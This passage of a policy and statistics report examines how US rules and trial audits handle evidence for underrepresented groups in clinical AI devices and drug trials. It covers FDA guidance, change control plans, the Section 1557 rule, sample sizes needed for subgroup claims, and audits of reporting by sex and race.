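The 2026 agenda also listed two documents, at an earlier stage of preparation, that could matter as much for underrepresented populations. One covers the use of clinical data in 510(k) submissions, and the other covers the choice of a predicate. If the second recommends choosing predicates with better evidence, new devices might less often be compared with ones that nobody tested on these populations.

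Regulation of generative AI is less developed. In August 2026, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use it and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence FDA will expect, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a summary by the law firm Katten. FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include draft guidance on the subject. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported in October 2026 that a senator had released draft legislation to give FDA new authority over AI.

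FDA's newer pages may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", because a presidential order of September 2026 changed the term federal agencies use. FDA (2026) says both terms will appear on its site during the transition. The new name does not change the content of the draft.

### Changing a model after authorisation

A developer that wants to improve its model after authorisation may need to make a new submission to FDA. For changes it can foresee, the developer can avoid this by including an optional predetermined change control plan in its original application. If FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make the modifications described in it without another submission.

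FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices on 4 December 2024, replacing a draft from April 2023, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. It issued a new version on 18 August 2025, which National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) describes as final. A separate guidance on these plans for medical devices in general was among FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2026.

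For an underrepresented population, a plan could offer an alternative to waiting or extrapolating. A developer with few Hispanic patients in its training data could plan to retrain the model as it collects data from more of them, then release the improved version without waiting for another review. But an update can help most patients and harm a few. Suppose a group accounts for 10% of patients with a disease, and an update raises sensitivity from 86% to 90% in everyone else but lowers it from 80% to 70% in the group. Overall sensitivity rises from 85.4% to 88%, so a developer that checks only the overall figure would release the update. The plan protects the group only if the tests for each update include results by group.

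### Software that FDA does not review

The draft guidance covers only software that needs a marketing submission. In January 2026, FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, whose four conditions for exemption appear above, and its guidance on wearable and wellness products. *FDA loosens the reins*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, finds that both revisions let companies sell more products without premarket review, in keeping with FDA's efforts to bring AI products to market faster and encourage their use. The decision-support guidance does not replace FDA's policies on software that advises patients or caregivers directly.

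The decision-support guidance is final and in use. For exempt products, the nearest equivalent to the device recommendations is FDA's advice to tell clinicians about untested sub-populations, but no FDA reviewer checks beforehand whether vendors have followed it.

### Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act

A separate federal rule applies to organisations that use clinical AI. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes FDA, published a rule extending this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools" (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024).

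The definition covers any tool that a hospital, clinic, insurer or other covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. The tool need not be software or a device regulated by FDA. Even a paper flowchart for deciding which patients to see first counts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. The rule therefore covers exempt software and the models that hospitals build for themselves. It does not apply to a software company that receives no federal money.

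Covered organisations have three duties:

- They must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
- They must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The first duty took effect in July 2024 and the other two on 1 May 2025. All three cover a risk score that uses a patient's age or sex. A program that reads only an X-ray image has no such input, so the last two duties do not require a hospital to identify it or reduce its risks, even if the program misses more disease in Black patients. Only the general prohibition applies to it. The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts" or require a hospital to test a tool by group or obtain results by group from the vendor.

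HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule and can require an organisation to remedy discrimination. If it cannot reach a voluntary settlement, it can begin proceedings to suspend or end federal funding. For a hospital that depends on federal money, that is a more serious threat than anything in FDA's guidances.

On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a court struck down the provisions of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) identifies the provisions affected. The section on decision tools was still in the regulations in July 2026. HHS announced in June that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the protections on sex that the court had left in place.

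A second change may weaken the rule more. On 23 July 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. Most of the ways clinical AI can fail a group fit this definition, since a developer with too few Black patients in its data rarely means to harm them.

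*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, from LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, explains that the change took effect immediately and is limited to Title VI, so the text of the Section 1557 rule stands. However, Section 1557 takes its prohibition of racial discrimination from Title VI, and HHS uses Title VI procedures to enforce it. HHS also justified the change by arguing that disparate-impact liability raises constitutional concerns and increases the cost of compliance. The Office for Civil Rights seems unlikely to pursue a hospital over software that unintentionally works less well for one racial group. The position on age and disability is less clear because those protections come from other laws.

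### The American rules by demand and stage

| Rule | Who must act | Demand by group | Binding? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General device regulations | Developers | None by name; validation for the intended use | Yes | Before and after sale |
| Special controls | Developers of one type of device | Whatever FDA sets for that type | Yes | Before sale, and afterwards if FDA so provides |
| FDORA diversity action plans, 2022 | Companies running certain device studies | Enrolment goals by age, sex, race and ethnicity | Yes, but the duty has not begun | Before the study |
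| FDA draft guidance on AI devices, 2025 | Developers | Representative test data; results by subgroup with confidence intervals; statistical power only for specific claims | No; still a draft in October 2026 | Application and labelling |
| FDA guidance on change control plans, 2024, reissued 2025 | Developers who want a plan | Depends on the tests in the plan | No; plans are optional | Application, for later updates |
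| FDA guidance on decision support, 2026 | Vendors of exempt software | Information on untested sub-populations | No | When clinicians use the software |
| Section 1557 rule, 2024 | Hospitals, insurers and others with federal money | No discrimination; reasonable efforts to find and reduce risks in tools that use traits such as race or age | Yes | During use |

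## Statistical theory: how many patients a subgroup claim needs

FDA's draft guidance asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients in each subgroup, but how many are needed depends on the claim. Showing that a drug works better in women than in men requires far more patients than showing that it works at all. Showing that software finds 90% of cancers in a small ethnic group requires enough members of that group who have cancer. The number needed in both cases can be calculated with simple algebra.

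### Differences between groups in a drug trial

Suppose N patients join a trial, and half take the drug and half a placebo. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much patients vary. The overall effect is the average outcome on the drug minus the average on placebo. Each average comes from N/2 patients, so the standard error of the effect, its typical error from chance alone, is

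√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now suppose half the patients are men and half are women. The interaction is the effect in women minus the effect in men. It combines four averages instead of two, each from only N/4 patients, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall effect. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, the trial needs four times as many patients to measure the interaction as precisely as the overall effect. Four times as many patients also gives the same chance of detecting the interaction if it is as large as the overall effect. If it is half as large, the standard error has to halve again, which takes 16 times as many patients.

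An interaction as large as the overall effect is a big difference between groups. The statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) uses a treatment with an average effect of 20. If the effect is 10 in one group and 30 in the other, the interaction is 20, and estimating it takes four times the original trial's sample size. If the effects are 15 and 25, the interaction is 10 and the factor is 16. If the effects are 0 and 40, the original trial is already large enough. Gelman had proposed the factor of 16 in a 2018 post with the same title. He considers an interaction half the size of the overall effect a reasonable default, but says this is an assumption about the subject being studied.

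Detecting smaller interactions takes even more patients. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials for Britain's National Health Service and found that detecting an interaction below 20% of the overall effect took at least 100 times as many patients as detecting the overall effect. This matches the algebra, since 4 ÷ 0.2² is 100. They considered interactions smaller than twice the overall effect much more likely in practice than larger ones.

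Companies commonly design trials with 80% power to detect the overall effect. Such a trial has 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004, *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*) and 10% power to detect one half as large. A statistically significant result from a trial with 10% power is likely to be misleading. In Gelman's simulation, the interaction estimates that reached significance averaged more than three times the true size.

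All these figures assume two groups of equal size. If the smaller group is a fraction f of the trial, two of the four averages come from fN/2 patients each and the other two from (1−f)N/2 each, so the standard error of the interaction becomes 2σ/√(N × f(1−f)). Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect therefore takes 1/(f(1−f)) times as many patients as detecting the overall effect.

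| Smaller group's share of the trial | Interaction as large as the overall effect | Interaction half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times the patients | 16 times |
| 25% | 5 times | 21 times |
| 10% | 11 times | 44 times |
| 5% | 21 times | 84 times |
| 1% | 101 times | 404 times |

A company that needs 1,000 patients to show that its drug works would need about 11,000 to detect even a large difference in a group that makes up 10% of the trial. The 1993 Act would therefore have been very hard to apply if NIH had interpreted "valid analysis" as requiring high statistical power. *Inclusion of women in clinical trials* says that trialists recognise such a requirement would make trials infeasible. It cites a commentary on the Act in which Freedman and colleagues argued against designing trials to detect interactions without prior evidence that the groups differ. It notes that they left unclear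 how anyone would obtain that evidence.

Measuring the drug's effect within each group takes fewer patients than comparing the effect between groups. For men and women, it still takes twice as many patients as measuring the overall effect, because each sex needs a full trial of its own. *Innovative design and modelling to improve sex and gender analysis* gives roughly the same figure and describes even that as often impractical. For a group that makes up 10% of a representative trial, it takes ten times as many patients.

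Researchers can also pool several trials, ideally using each patient's data rather than published averages. But pooling depends on earlier trials having recorded and shared results by group. *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews* reports on 189 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that combines medical studies, that had planned to compare a treatment's effect across ages. Of these, 162 never made the comparison, commonly because the trials had not supplied enough data.

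### False alarms

Chance can also make subgroups appear to differ when they don't. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. If they test ten subgroups and the treatment works equally well in all of them, the chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 subgroups it is about 64%. These figures assume the tests are independent, but subgroups overlap because each patient has a sex, an age and a race, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

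Even so, a developer who runs all the subgroup analyses that FDA's draft recommends will often find a difference somewhere by chance. A common correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold for each is 0.5%, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm just below 5%. To keep 80% power at that threshold, a study needs about 70% more patients.

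In a trial of the stroke drug clomethiazole, the 545 patients with one severe type of stroke appeared to benefit, while the other 808 did slightly worse, and the interaction was statistically significant. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* argues that anyone who believes this result has to explain both why the drug might help the 545 and why it might harm the 808, and that a follow-up trial is questionable without both explanations.

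Another error is to test each group separately and compare whether the results are statistically significant. Brookes and colleagues simulated trials in which the treatment worked equally well in both groups. A formal test of interaction found a false difference in 5% of these trials, as expected, while separate tests suggested a difference in 7% to 66%.

A small group has less statistical power. If a drug works equally well in everyone and a trial has 80% power overall, the effect has a 76% chance of reaching significance in a group making up 90% of participants and a 14% chance in the other 10%. About two times in three, the effect will be significant in the majority but not in the minority. A regulator that withheld drugs from every group without a significant result of its own would deny this minority an effective drug about six times in seven.

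The CONSORT statement, a standard for reporting trials, recommends planning subgroup analyses in advance and including a test of interaction. Reviews of medical and surgical trials published between 1985 and 2006 found that only 6% to 43% reported such a test, according to *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that a nonsignificant interaction test can give a false sense of consistency, because trials rarely have the power to detect an interaction.

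### How many patients an accuracy claim needs

Testing diagnostic software is simpler than testing a drug because it needs no placebo group. To estimate a proportion p, such as sensitivity, to within d either way, a developer needs

n = z²p(1−p)/d²

patients, where z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 139.

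All 139 must have the disease and belong to the group in question. If 10% of the group's members have the disease, the developer needs about 1,390 of them. At 1%, which is still common for a disease that doctors screen for, the developer needs about 13,900. If the group makes up 12% of patients and the study takes patients as they come, total enrolment is about 11,600 (1,390 ÷ 0.12) at 10% prevalence and about 116,000 at 1%.

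Telling two sensitivities apart takes more. For 80% power, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] ÷ (p₁−p₂)²

diseased patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. The table gives the results, rounded.

| Aim | Diseased patients per group | All patients per group, 10% prevalence | All patients per group, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points | 139 | 1,390 | 13,900 |
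| Tell 90% from 80% | 196 | 1,960 | 19,600 |
| Tell 90% from 85% | 680 | 6,800 | 68,000 |

In a representative study, the smaller group needs about 135 diseased patients instead of 196 to reveal a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. It needs fewer because the other 88% of patients include about seven times as many diseased people, so sensitivity in that group can be estimated fairly precisely. The whole study would still need about 11,300 people at 10% prevalence.

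Specificity is much easier to estimate precisely than sensitivity, because most patients do not have the disease. A sample of 1,390 people at 10% prevalence contains about 1,250 without it, enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 2 percentage points. A developer may therefore publish a precise false-alarm rate for a group while knowing very little about how many cases the software misses in that group. Reporting only the total number of patients in each group hides this difference in precision.

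Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make the same point about audits that look for a gap in error rates. For missed cases, the effective sample size is the number of diseased patients in the smaller group. They tested an audit procedure on synthetic data with known disparities and found that statistical significance was only loosely related to the size of a gap. It was much more closely related to the gap's size relative to the smallest gap the sample could detect. When an audit finds no gap, the software may be fair, the auditors may have examined the wrong features or the group may have been too small, and the output looks the same in all three cases.

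Walston and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to tuberculosis software, because the World Health Organization recommends a sensitivity near 90% and most of the studies report how many patients had the disease. They required 139 tuberculosis patients of each sex. One study in Lesotho and South Africa, where 10% of patients had tuberculosis, therefore needed at least 2,798 people but had 1,232. Another dataset had 5,887 patients, but only 0.3% of them had tuberculosis, so it would have needed more than 51,000 patients of each sex. Of the 21 datasets, 14 probably failed this test.

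The researchers call their threshold generous. With 139 diseased men and 139 diseased women, a study has about a 24% chance of detecting a true gap between sensitivities of 90% and 85%, so one that meets the threshold could easily miss such a gap. Sex is the easiest subgroup to study because it divides patients almost in half. Race was much harder to study in the same literature, where the typical dataset was about 65% White.

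### How much an overall figure can hide

The worst case in the Lunit example came from a formula for the lowest sensitivity that a group with share x can have when overall sensitivity is S:

S_min = 1 − (1−S)/x

In the formula, x must be the group's share of the patients who have the disease, because sensitivity is measured only in those patients. Walston and colleagues used the group's share of the whole test set, which is the same only if the disease is equally common in every group. Suppose the overall sensitivity is 90%, and a group makes up 12% of patients but has the disease at twice the rate of the others. Its share of the diseased patients is then 21%, and its sensitivity cannot be below 53%. Using 12% as x would give a minimum of 17%. If the disease were half as common in the group as in the others, the group's share of cases would be 6%, and the software could miss all of the group's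 cases.

A regulator could also use the formula to find the overall figure that would guarantee a given performance in the group. For a group with 12% of the cases to have a sensitivity of at least 80%, whatever the sensitivity in other groups, overall sensitivity must be at least 97.6%. Few products reach that, so an overall figure alone is almost never enough to establish how software performs in a small group. The guarantee applies only to the patients in the test set, and extending it to future patients adds the usual sampling error.

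### What small samples can still show

A test too small to estimate sensitivity precisely may still rule out a high miss rate. Suppose the software finds the disease in all 30 diseased patients from a group. If its true miss rate were 10%, the chance of finding all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, about 4%. So zero misses in 30 rules out a miss rate above about 10% with roughly 95% confidence. In general, zero misses in n such patients rules out a miss rate above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

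The developer cannot count on the software detecting all 30 cases. Software with a true sensitivity of 90% would miss at least one 96% of the time, and even at 97% sensitivity it would do so 60% of the time. A rule requiring zero misses would reject a lot of good software.

A rule that allows a few misses works better at this size. If software misses seven or more of the 30 diseased patients, its sensitivity is probably below 90%, because software with 90% sensitivity would miss that many less than 3% of the time. Software with a true sensitivity of 70% in the group would miss that many 84% of the time, but at 80% the chance falls to 39%. A sample of 30 diseased patients can therefore reveal a gross failure fairly reliably, but not a moderate one. At 10% prevalence, finding those patients requires 300 members of the group rather than 1,390.

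A study with ten diseased patients can fail to detect even gross failures. The software would have to miss four of the ten for its sensitivity to differ significantly from 90%, and software with a true miss rate of 20% would miss at least four only 12% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that in still smaller groups, no disparity reaches significance, however large.

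*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group like this as unresolved, and reporting its size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If someone suspects harm in a group too small for a statistical test, it suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how membership of the group could affect the outcome. For example, anyone who knew what the cost-based algorithm predicted had reason to worry without a subgroup test.

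### Finding enough labelled cases

Each participant in a drug trial has to volunteer, take an unproven drug and wait for the outcome. Developers of diagnostic AI can run their software on images that hospitals stored years ago, at no risk to the patients, and can run the next version on the same images. But they don't have enough images with a reliable diagnosis.

Labelling a medical image takes an expert 2 to 15 minutes, according to a figure cited in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025). If nobody knows in advance which patients have the disease, a developer has to label all 1,390 images from the group to find 139 cases, which takes one expert between 46 and 348 hours. A reference standard that requires agreement among three specialists takes at least three times as long. This is expensive but far cheaper than recruiting thousands of trial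 participants. If the reference standard is a biopsy, experts can label images only from patients who have had one.

The advantage is smaller for some kinds of clinical AI. For a sepsis alarm, stored records already reflect how doctors treated each patient, so when early treatment saves a patient, a correct alarm may look false. A reader study also takes up doctors' time. If a developer wants to show that the software improves doctors' readings equally in two groups, the claim is about an interaction, and the required sample size rises much as it does in drug trials.

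Enriched sampling deliberately includes more diseased patients, or more members of small groups, than a representative sample would. A test set with 139 diseased and 139 healthy patients from each of five groups has 1,390 people. A representative sample would need about 11,600 people to include 139 diseased patients from a single group that makes up 12% of the patients. Enrichment changes how common the disease is in the test set, so the developer has to calculate positive predictive value using the real prevalence in the group.

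Enriched samples also require careful case selection. If a hospital's archive contains mainly advanced cancers, the software will find a larger share of them than it would of the cancers seen in ordinary use. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated the general problem in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using conversations whose users had rated a chatbot's answers. They drew samples in which rejected answers were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed them as if the samples were random. The estimates stayed biased however many ratings they used, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. If the developer knows each case's chance of selection, it can correct for this by giving more weight to cases that were less likely to be chosen. This is usually impossible with a collection of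 interesting cases that doctors happened to save.

Developers could pool their cases. Seven companies with 20 diseased patients each from some group would have 140 between them. Every product should be run on all the pooled images, because combining the results of seven separate tests would show only average performance, which could conceal one bad product. Walston and colleagues propose benchmark datasets sized by the same formula, and see a role for shared laboratories that help hospitals test products. Shared test sets would spread the cost of labelling over many products, but they have to stay secret, since training on the test images would inflate a product's results. They also need new cases as scanners and patients change. Hospitals can add cases once software is in use, but only if they confirm the diagnoses of patients the software cleared as well as those it flagged.

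Unlabelled data can also reduce the number of labelled patients needed. Gao and Gronsbell's method uses the labelled patients in a group to estimate how the software's score, along with other patient information, relates to actual disease. It then predicts each unlabelled patient's chance of disease and calculates performance over all of them. In two real audits, one of health records and one of medical images, the method cut the variance of the estimates by about half. This is equivalent to doubling the number of labelled patients, so around 70 labelled cases might give the same precision as 139.

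Shanmugam and Sadhuka (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, report larger gains from a method that also compares several models on the same patients. Across four fields, including healthcare, the method's error was 5.1 times lower than with labelled data alone. Gao and Gronsbell's method assumes that the labelled patients are a random sample of all patients. That assumption fails if, for example, a hospital confirms diagnoses only for patients whom the software flagged.

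### Borrowing strength across groups

Statisticians can also use data from other groups to improve the estimate for a small group. If software works well for Black men aged 60 and for Black women aged 50, those results may help estimate how well it works for Black women aged 60. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) build a second statistical model of how the software's scores vary with sex, age, race and other characteristics, among patients with and without the disease. They fit it to all the patients together, then use it to simulate scores for each group and calculate performance from those scores.

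They tested the method on a simulated population of five million people and on records of American hospital patients with diabetes, where the full data gave them the right answer for comparison. It usually beat the ordinary estimates, and the gain was largest in the smallest groups. But when the second model left out real interactions between characteristics, the method's errors were larger than those of estimates based only on the group's own patients. They recommend checking how well the second model predicts data it has not seen, and using the ordinary estimate if it predicts poorly.

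Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, used some of the same diabetes records and found that few patients remain when groups overlap. Their sample of 5,000 included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were 80 or older, and six of those were Hispanic. Their method fits a regression to the separate results for all 32 combinations of race, age and sex. A penalty pulls the results towards what the groups have in common, and they set its strength by testing on held-out data. With no penalty, each group keeps its own result, while a very strong penalty gives every group the same average.

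The method gave much more accurate estimates for groups of 25 patients or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should, whereas those from the method of Miller and colleagues were too narrow and missed it too often. A 20% narrower interval is useful, but it is equivalent to testing 56% more patients, which is far less than the increase from six patients to 139. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between groups in missed cases, and concluded that the samples were too small to be conclusive, not that the software performed equally well.

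All these methods assume that a small group resembles the others in some way. In the standard version that Kawano and colleagues build on, the estimate for a group is a weighted average of its own result and a prediction based on the other groups. The weight on its own result is V ÷ (V + E), where V is the variance in true performance between groups that the prediction doesn't explain, and E is the sampling variance of the group's result.

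Suppose data from the other groups suggest a sensitivity of 90%, and true sensitivities usually vary by about 3 points from group to group. In a small group, the software finds six of ten cases, a sensitivity of 60%. If sampling error is calculated for ten cases at 90% sensitivity, the group's own result gets a weight of 9%, and the model's estimate is 87%. If the six out of ten was bad luck, 87% is probably a much better estimate than 60%. But if the software fails in this group for a reason that does not affect the others, such as redness that is hard to see on dark skin, the model's estimate hides the failure. With 139 cases and the same 60% result, the weight would be 58% and the estimate 73%, which would at least signal a possible problem. Kawano and colleagues point out that the assumptions matter most in the smallest groups, whose estimates depend most on data from other groups.

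Developers who use such a model should therefore report the group's own result beside the model's estimate. Borrowing is most appropriate when there is good reason to think the groups are alike. Without such a reason, the case for requiring subgroup evidence is strongest.

Drug researchers use similar methods. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from identical phase 3 trials that pulling subgroup results towards each other can predict treatment effects better than standard estimates do. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) includes borrowing information across populations within a trial, but it does not cover devices.

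## Audits: what drug trials and AI devices report by group

Several research teams have examined what trials reported after the rules on women and minorities took effect. They collect journal articles, registry entries or FDA documents, and count how many show who took part and how many give results for each group. Auditors later made the same two counts for AI devices.

### NIH-funded trials, 2004 to 2015

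Stacie Geller's team audited randomised trials in leading medical journals three times, using articles from 2004, 2009 and 2015. *Inclusion, analysis, and reporting of sex and race/ethnicity in clinical trials* (2011) reports the second audit, and *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (Geller, Koch and colleagues, 2018) reports the third. The first two audits covered trials with any federal funding in nine journals, and the third covered NIH-funded trials in 14.

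| | 2004 | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in the audit | 69 | 86 | 142 |
| Trials that enrolled both sexes | 46 | 56 | 107 |
| Women's share of participants in those trials | 37% (average) | 37% (median) | 46% (median) |
| Of those trials, share with a result by sex | 13%, including trials that only adjusted for sex | 25% | 26%, including trials that only adjusted for sex |
| Of all trials, share with any analysis by race or ethnicity | 13% | 36% | 13% |

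Women's share of participants rose, although 16 of the 107 trials in 2015 enrolled fewer than 30% women. In 2015, almost three-quarters of the trials that enrolled both sexes still did not report results by sex.

Even the 26% is an overestimate, because it includes trials whose researchers adjusted for sex, meaning they allowed for men and women having different average outcomes regardless of treatment. Adjustment still produces one treatment effect for everybody, so it doesn't show whether the drug worked as well in women as in men.

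Geller and colleagues found no statistically significant change in enrolment, analysis or reporting across the three audits. But with only 46 trials in one year and 107 in another, a real doubling from 13% to 26% would reach significance only about half the time, so reporting by sex may have improved somewhat between 2004 and 2015.

The figures for race are harder to interpret. A fall from 36% to 13% is unlikely to be due to chance in samples of this size, which conflicts with the finding of no significant change. The team may have counted more kinds of analysis in 2009 than in the other two years. If so, about one trial in eight probably reported anything by race in both 2004 and 2015.

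An earlier audit, *Women subjects in NIH-funded clinical research literature*, found that between a quarter and a third of studies that included women analysed their data by sex, and that this share did not change significantly over five years. So the share in journals seems to have stayed at about a quarter or less for a long time.

These audits do not measure how many researchers broke NIH rules. NIH requires a valid analysis only in phase 3 trials, and the audits included other trials too. NIH also did not require anyone to publish the analysis until late 2017, so a team could follow the rules and still be counted as having reported nothing. All three audits predate that requirement and cannot show whether it works. Geller and colleagues recommended that journals set strong policies of their own.

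### What NIH recorded

NIH knew much more about enrolment than about analysis. According to GAO's *National Institutes of Health* (2015), 16.4 million women took part in NIH-funded clinical research in fiscal year 2014. They made up 57% of participants, and women had outnumbered men since 2005. But NIH could not give the share of its phase 3 trials designed to look for sex differences. Its officials relied on peer reviewers and programme officers (the staff who oversee grants) to enforce the requirement, but the programme officers' reporting system had no field for recording what they found.

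The 57% is higher than the figures in Geller's audits because NIH counted all participants together, while the audits took the median across trials. A single survey of a million women raises NIH's figure substantially but barely changes a median. GAO warned that an agency-wide total could hide low enrolment of women in particular fields, such as heart disease, and found that NIH did not routinely check for this.

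By 2000, NIH had a central system for monitoring enrolment, but GAO was recommending that it do more to put the analysis requirement into practice. After the 2015 report, NIH added questions about analysis by sex to its programme officers' checklist, and by June 2020 it was collecting summary data. According to GAO, NIH first published figures on analysis in its December 2021 report to Congress, more than 28 years after the Act. The figures cover the analyses researchers planned, which may differ from those they published.

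### Enrolment of women and minorities

Other audits also find that women now make up about half of trial participants overall. *Analysis of Female Enrollment and Participant Sex by Burden of Disease* reports that the yearly median share of women in American trials from 2000 to 2020 ranged from 41% in 2002 to 60% in 2018. *Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies* reports that women averaged 51% of participants in trials behind FDA approvals from 2014 to 2019 and about 50% in 2022 and 2023. Their share remained near 40% in trials for cancer and heart disease.

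A trial population that is 40% women has too few women for some diseases and about the right number for others. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* (Zaaijer and Groen, 2026) therefore compared the share of women in each trial population with the share among people who have the disease. It covered 195 drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2023, excluding drugs for rare diseases. Of 191 trial populations for diseases that affect both sexes, 83 had the expected share of women, 44 had a higher share and 64 had a lower one, so women's enrolment was adequate or better in about two-thirds.

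The shortfalls were concentrated in a few fields. Women were underrepresented in 8 of 11 trial populations for heart and circulatory disease and in 13 of 19 for autoimmune and inflammatory disease. Eight of those 13 were for psoriasis, where women make up about 54% of patients but averaged only 30% of participants. In cancers that affect both sexes, women's share of participants matched their share of patients in 10 of 12 trial populations.

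"Matched" here means that a statistical test found no significant difference, so small trials can easily count as matched. If a disease affected men and women equally, a trial with 41 women among 100 patients would count. Trials that lead to approval are often much larger, so this probably changes the totals only a little. Zaaijer and Groen found no trend over the nine years but caution that nine yearly figures are too few to show that enrolment was stable.

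UC Irvine School of Medicine's *Study Shows Progress in Women’s Inclusion in Clinical Trials* (2026) stresses that enrolling enough women does not ensure that anyone analyses their results. It reports that researchers sometimes analyse effectiveness by sex but typically report side effects for all participants together.

Even in simple counts of who took part, trials have reported race much less often than sex. Turner, Steinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Race/ethnicity reporting and representation in US clinical trials*, examined 20,692 US trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov, which had about 4.76 million participants in total. Only 43% reported any information on race or ethnicity. Among trials registered after the 2007 law on posting results, 98% reported participants' sex and 45% reported any race or ethnicity.

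Trials reporting any data on race or ethnicity rose from 26% of those registered in 2008 to 91% of those registered in 2018. The 2018 figure is less certain because Turner and colleagues collected their data in March 2020, when only 213 trials from 2018 had posted results, compared with 2,334 from 2008. Those 213 had started, finished and reported within about two years, so they may not be typical. Only 41% of them gave separate counts for White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian participants, so many trials that reported race still omitted a count for at least one of these groups.

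Enrolment changed much more slowly than reporting. The combined share of minority participants grew by about 1.7% a year. In trials that reported all five groups, the median share of Hispanic participants was 6%, while Hispanic people made up 16% of the population in the 2010 census. Of these trials, 74% had no American Indian participants.

Some of these zeros are unavoidable. More than half of the trials registered since 2007 had fewer than 50 participants. A random sample of 50 people has about a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. A sample of that size would almost always include Black people, who are about 13% of the population, yet 21% of the trials had no Black participants. The choice of sites, eligibility rules or recruitment methods must explain most of those cases.

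The comparison with the census is also rough, because many diseases affect some groups more than others. Turner and colleagues used it because it works for trials of any disease. They found that the odds of reporting race or ethnicity were less than half as high for industry-funded and academic trials as for government-funded ones, after adjusting for size, phase and other features. This is consistent with federal funding rules having an effect, though government agencies may also fund different kinds of researchers.

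### Results by group in FDA's drug files

The 1998 Demographic Rule requires companies to give FDA their results by sex, age and race, so FDA may hold analyses that never reach a journal. In *Participation of the elderly, women, and minorities in pivotal trials*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2016) read FDA's medical and statistical reviews of 86 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2013 for 92 uses. For more than 80% of those uses, FDA reviewers had made public an analysis of the drug's effectiveness by age, sex and race in at least one of the main trials. An audit of journals alone would probably have missed many of these analyses.

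*Despite the FDA's five-year plan, Black patients remain inadequately represented* (Green, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It used FDA's Drug Trials Snapshots from May 2014 to July 2021, according to CenterWatch's *FDA’s Five-Year Diversity Strategy Fell Short for Black Patients*. Fewer than 20% of the drugs had any results on benefits or side effects for Black patients. The typical drug's trials had a third of the Black participants needed for adequate representation. Neither figure improved during the action plan on subgroups that FDA started in 2015.

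Both findings can be right, because the two teams counted different things. Downing and colleagues counted a drug if reviewers had analysed results by race in any form, even though a comparison of White patients with everyone else may reveal nothing about Black patients in particular. They also counted a drug if a reviewer said a group was too small to analyse, reasoning that the reviewer had tried. Such statements must have been common, because the main trials for each cancer drug use had 490 patients on average, and Black patients made up 7.4% of participants across all the drugs. At that share, cancer drug trials of average size would have included about 36 Black patients, split between the treatment and comparison groups.

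The 1998 rule appears to have made companies and reviewers look at results by group, as its text requires, but the trials often had too few Black patients for those results to be meaningful.

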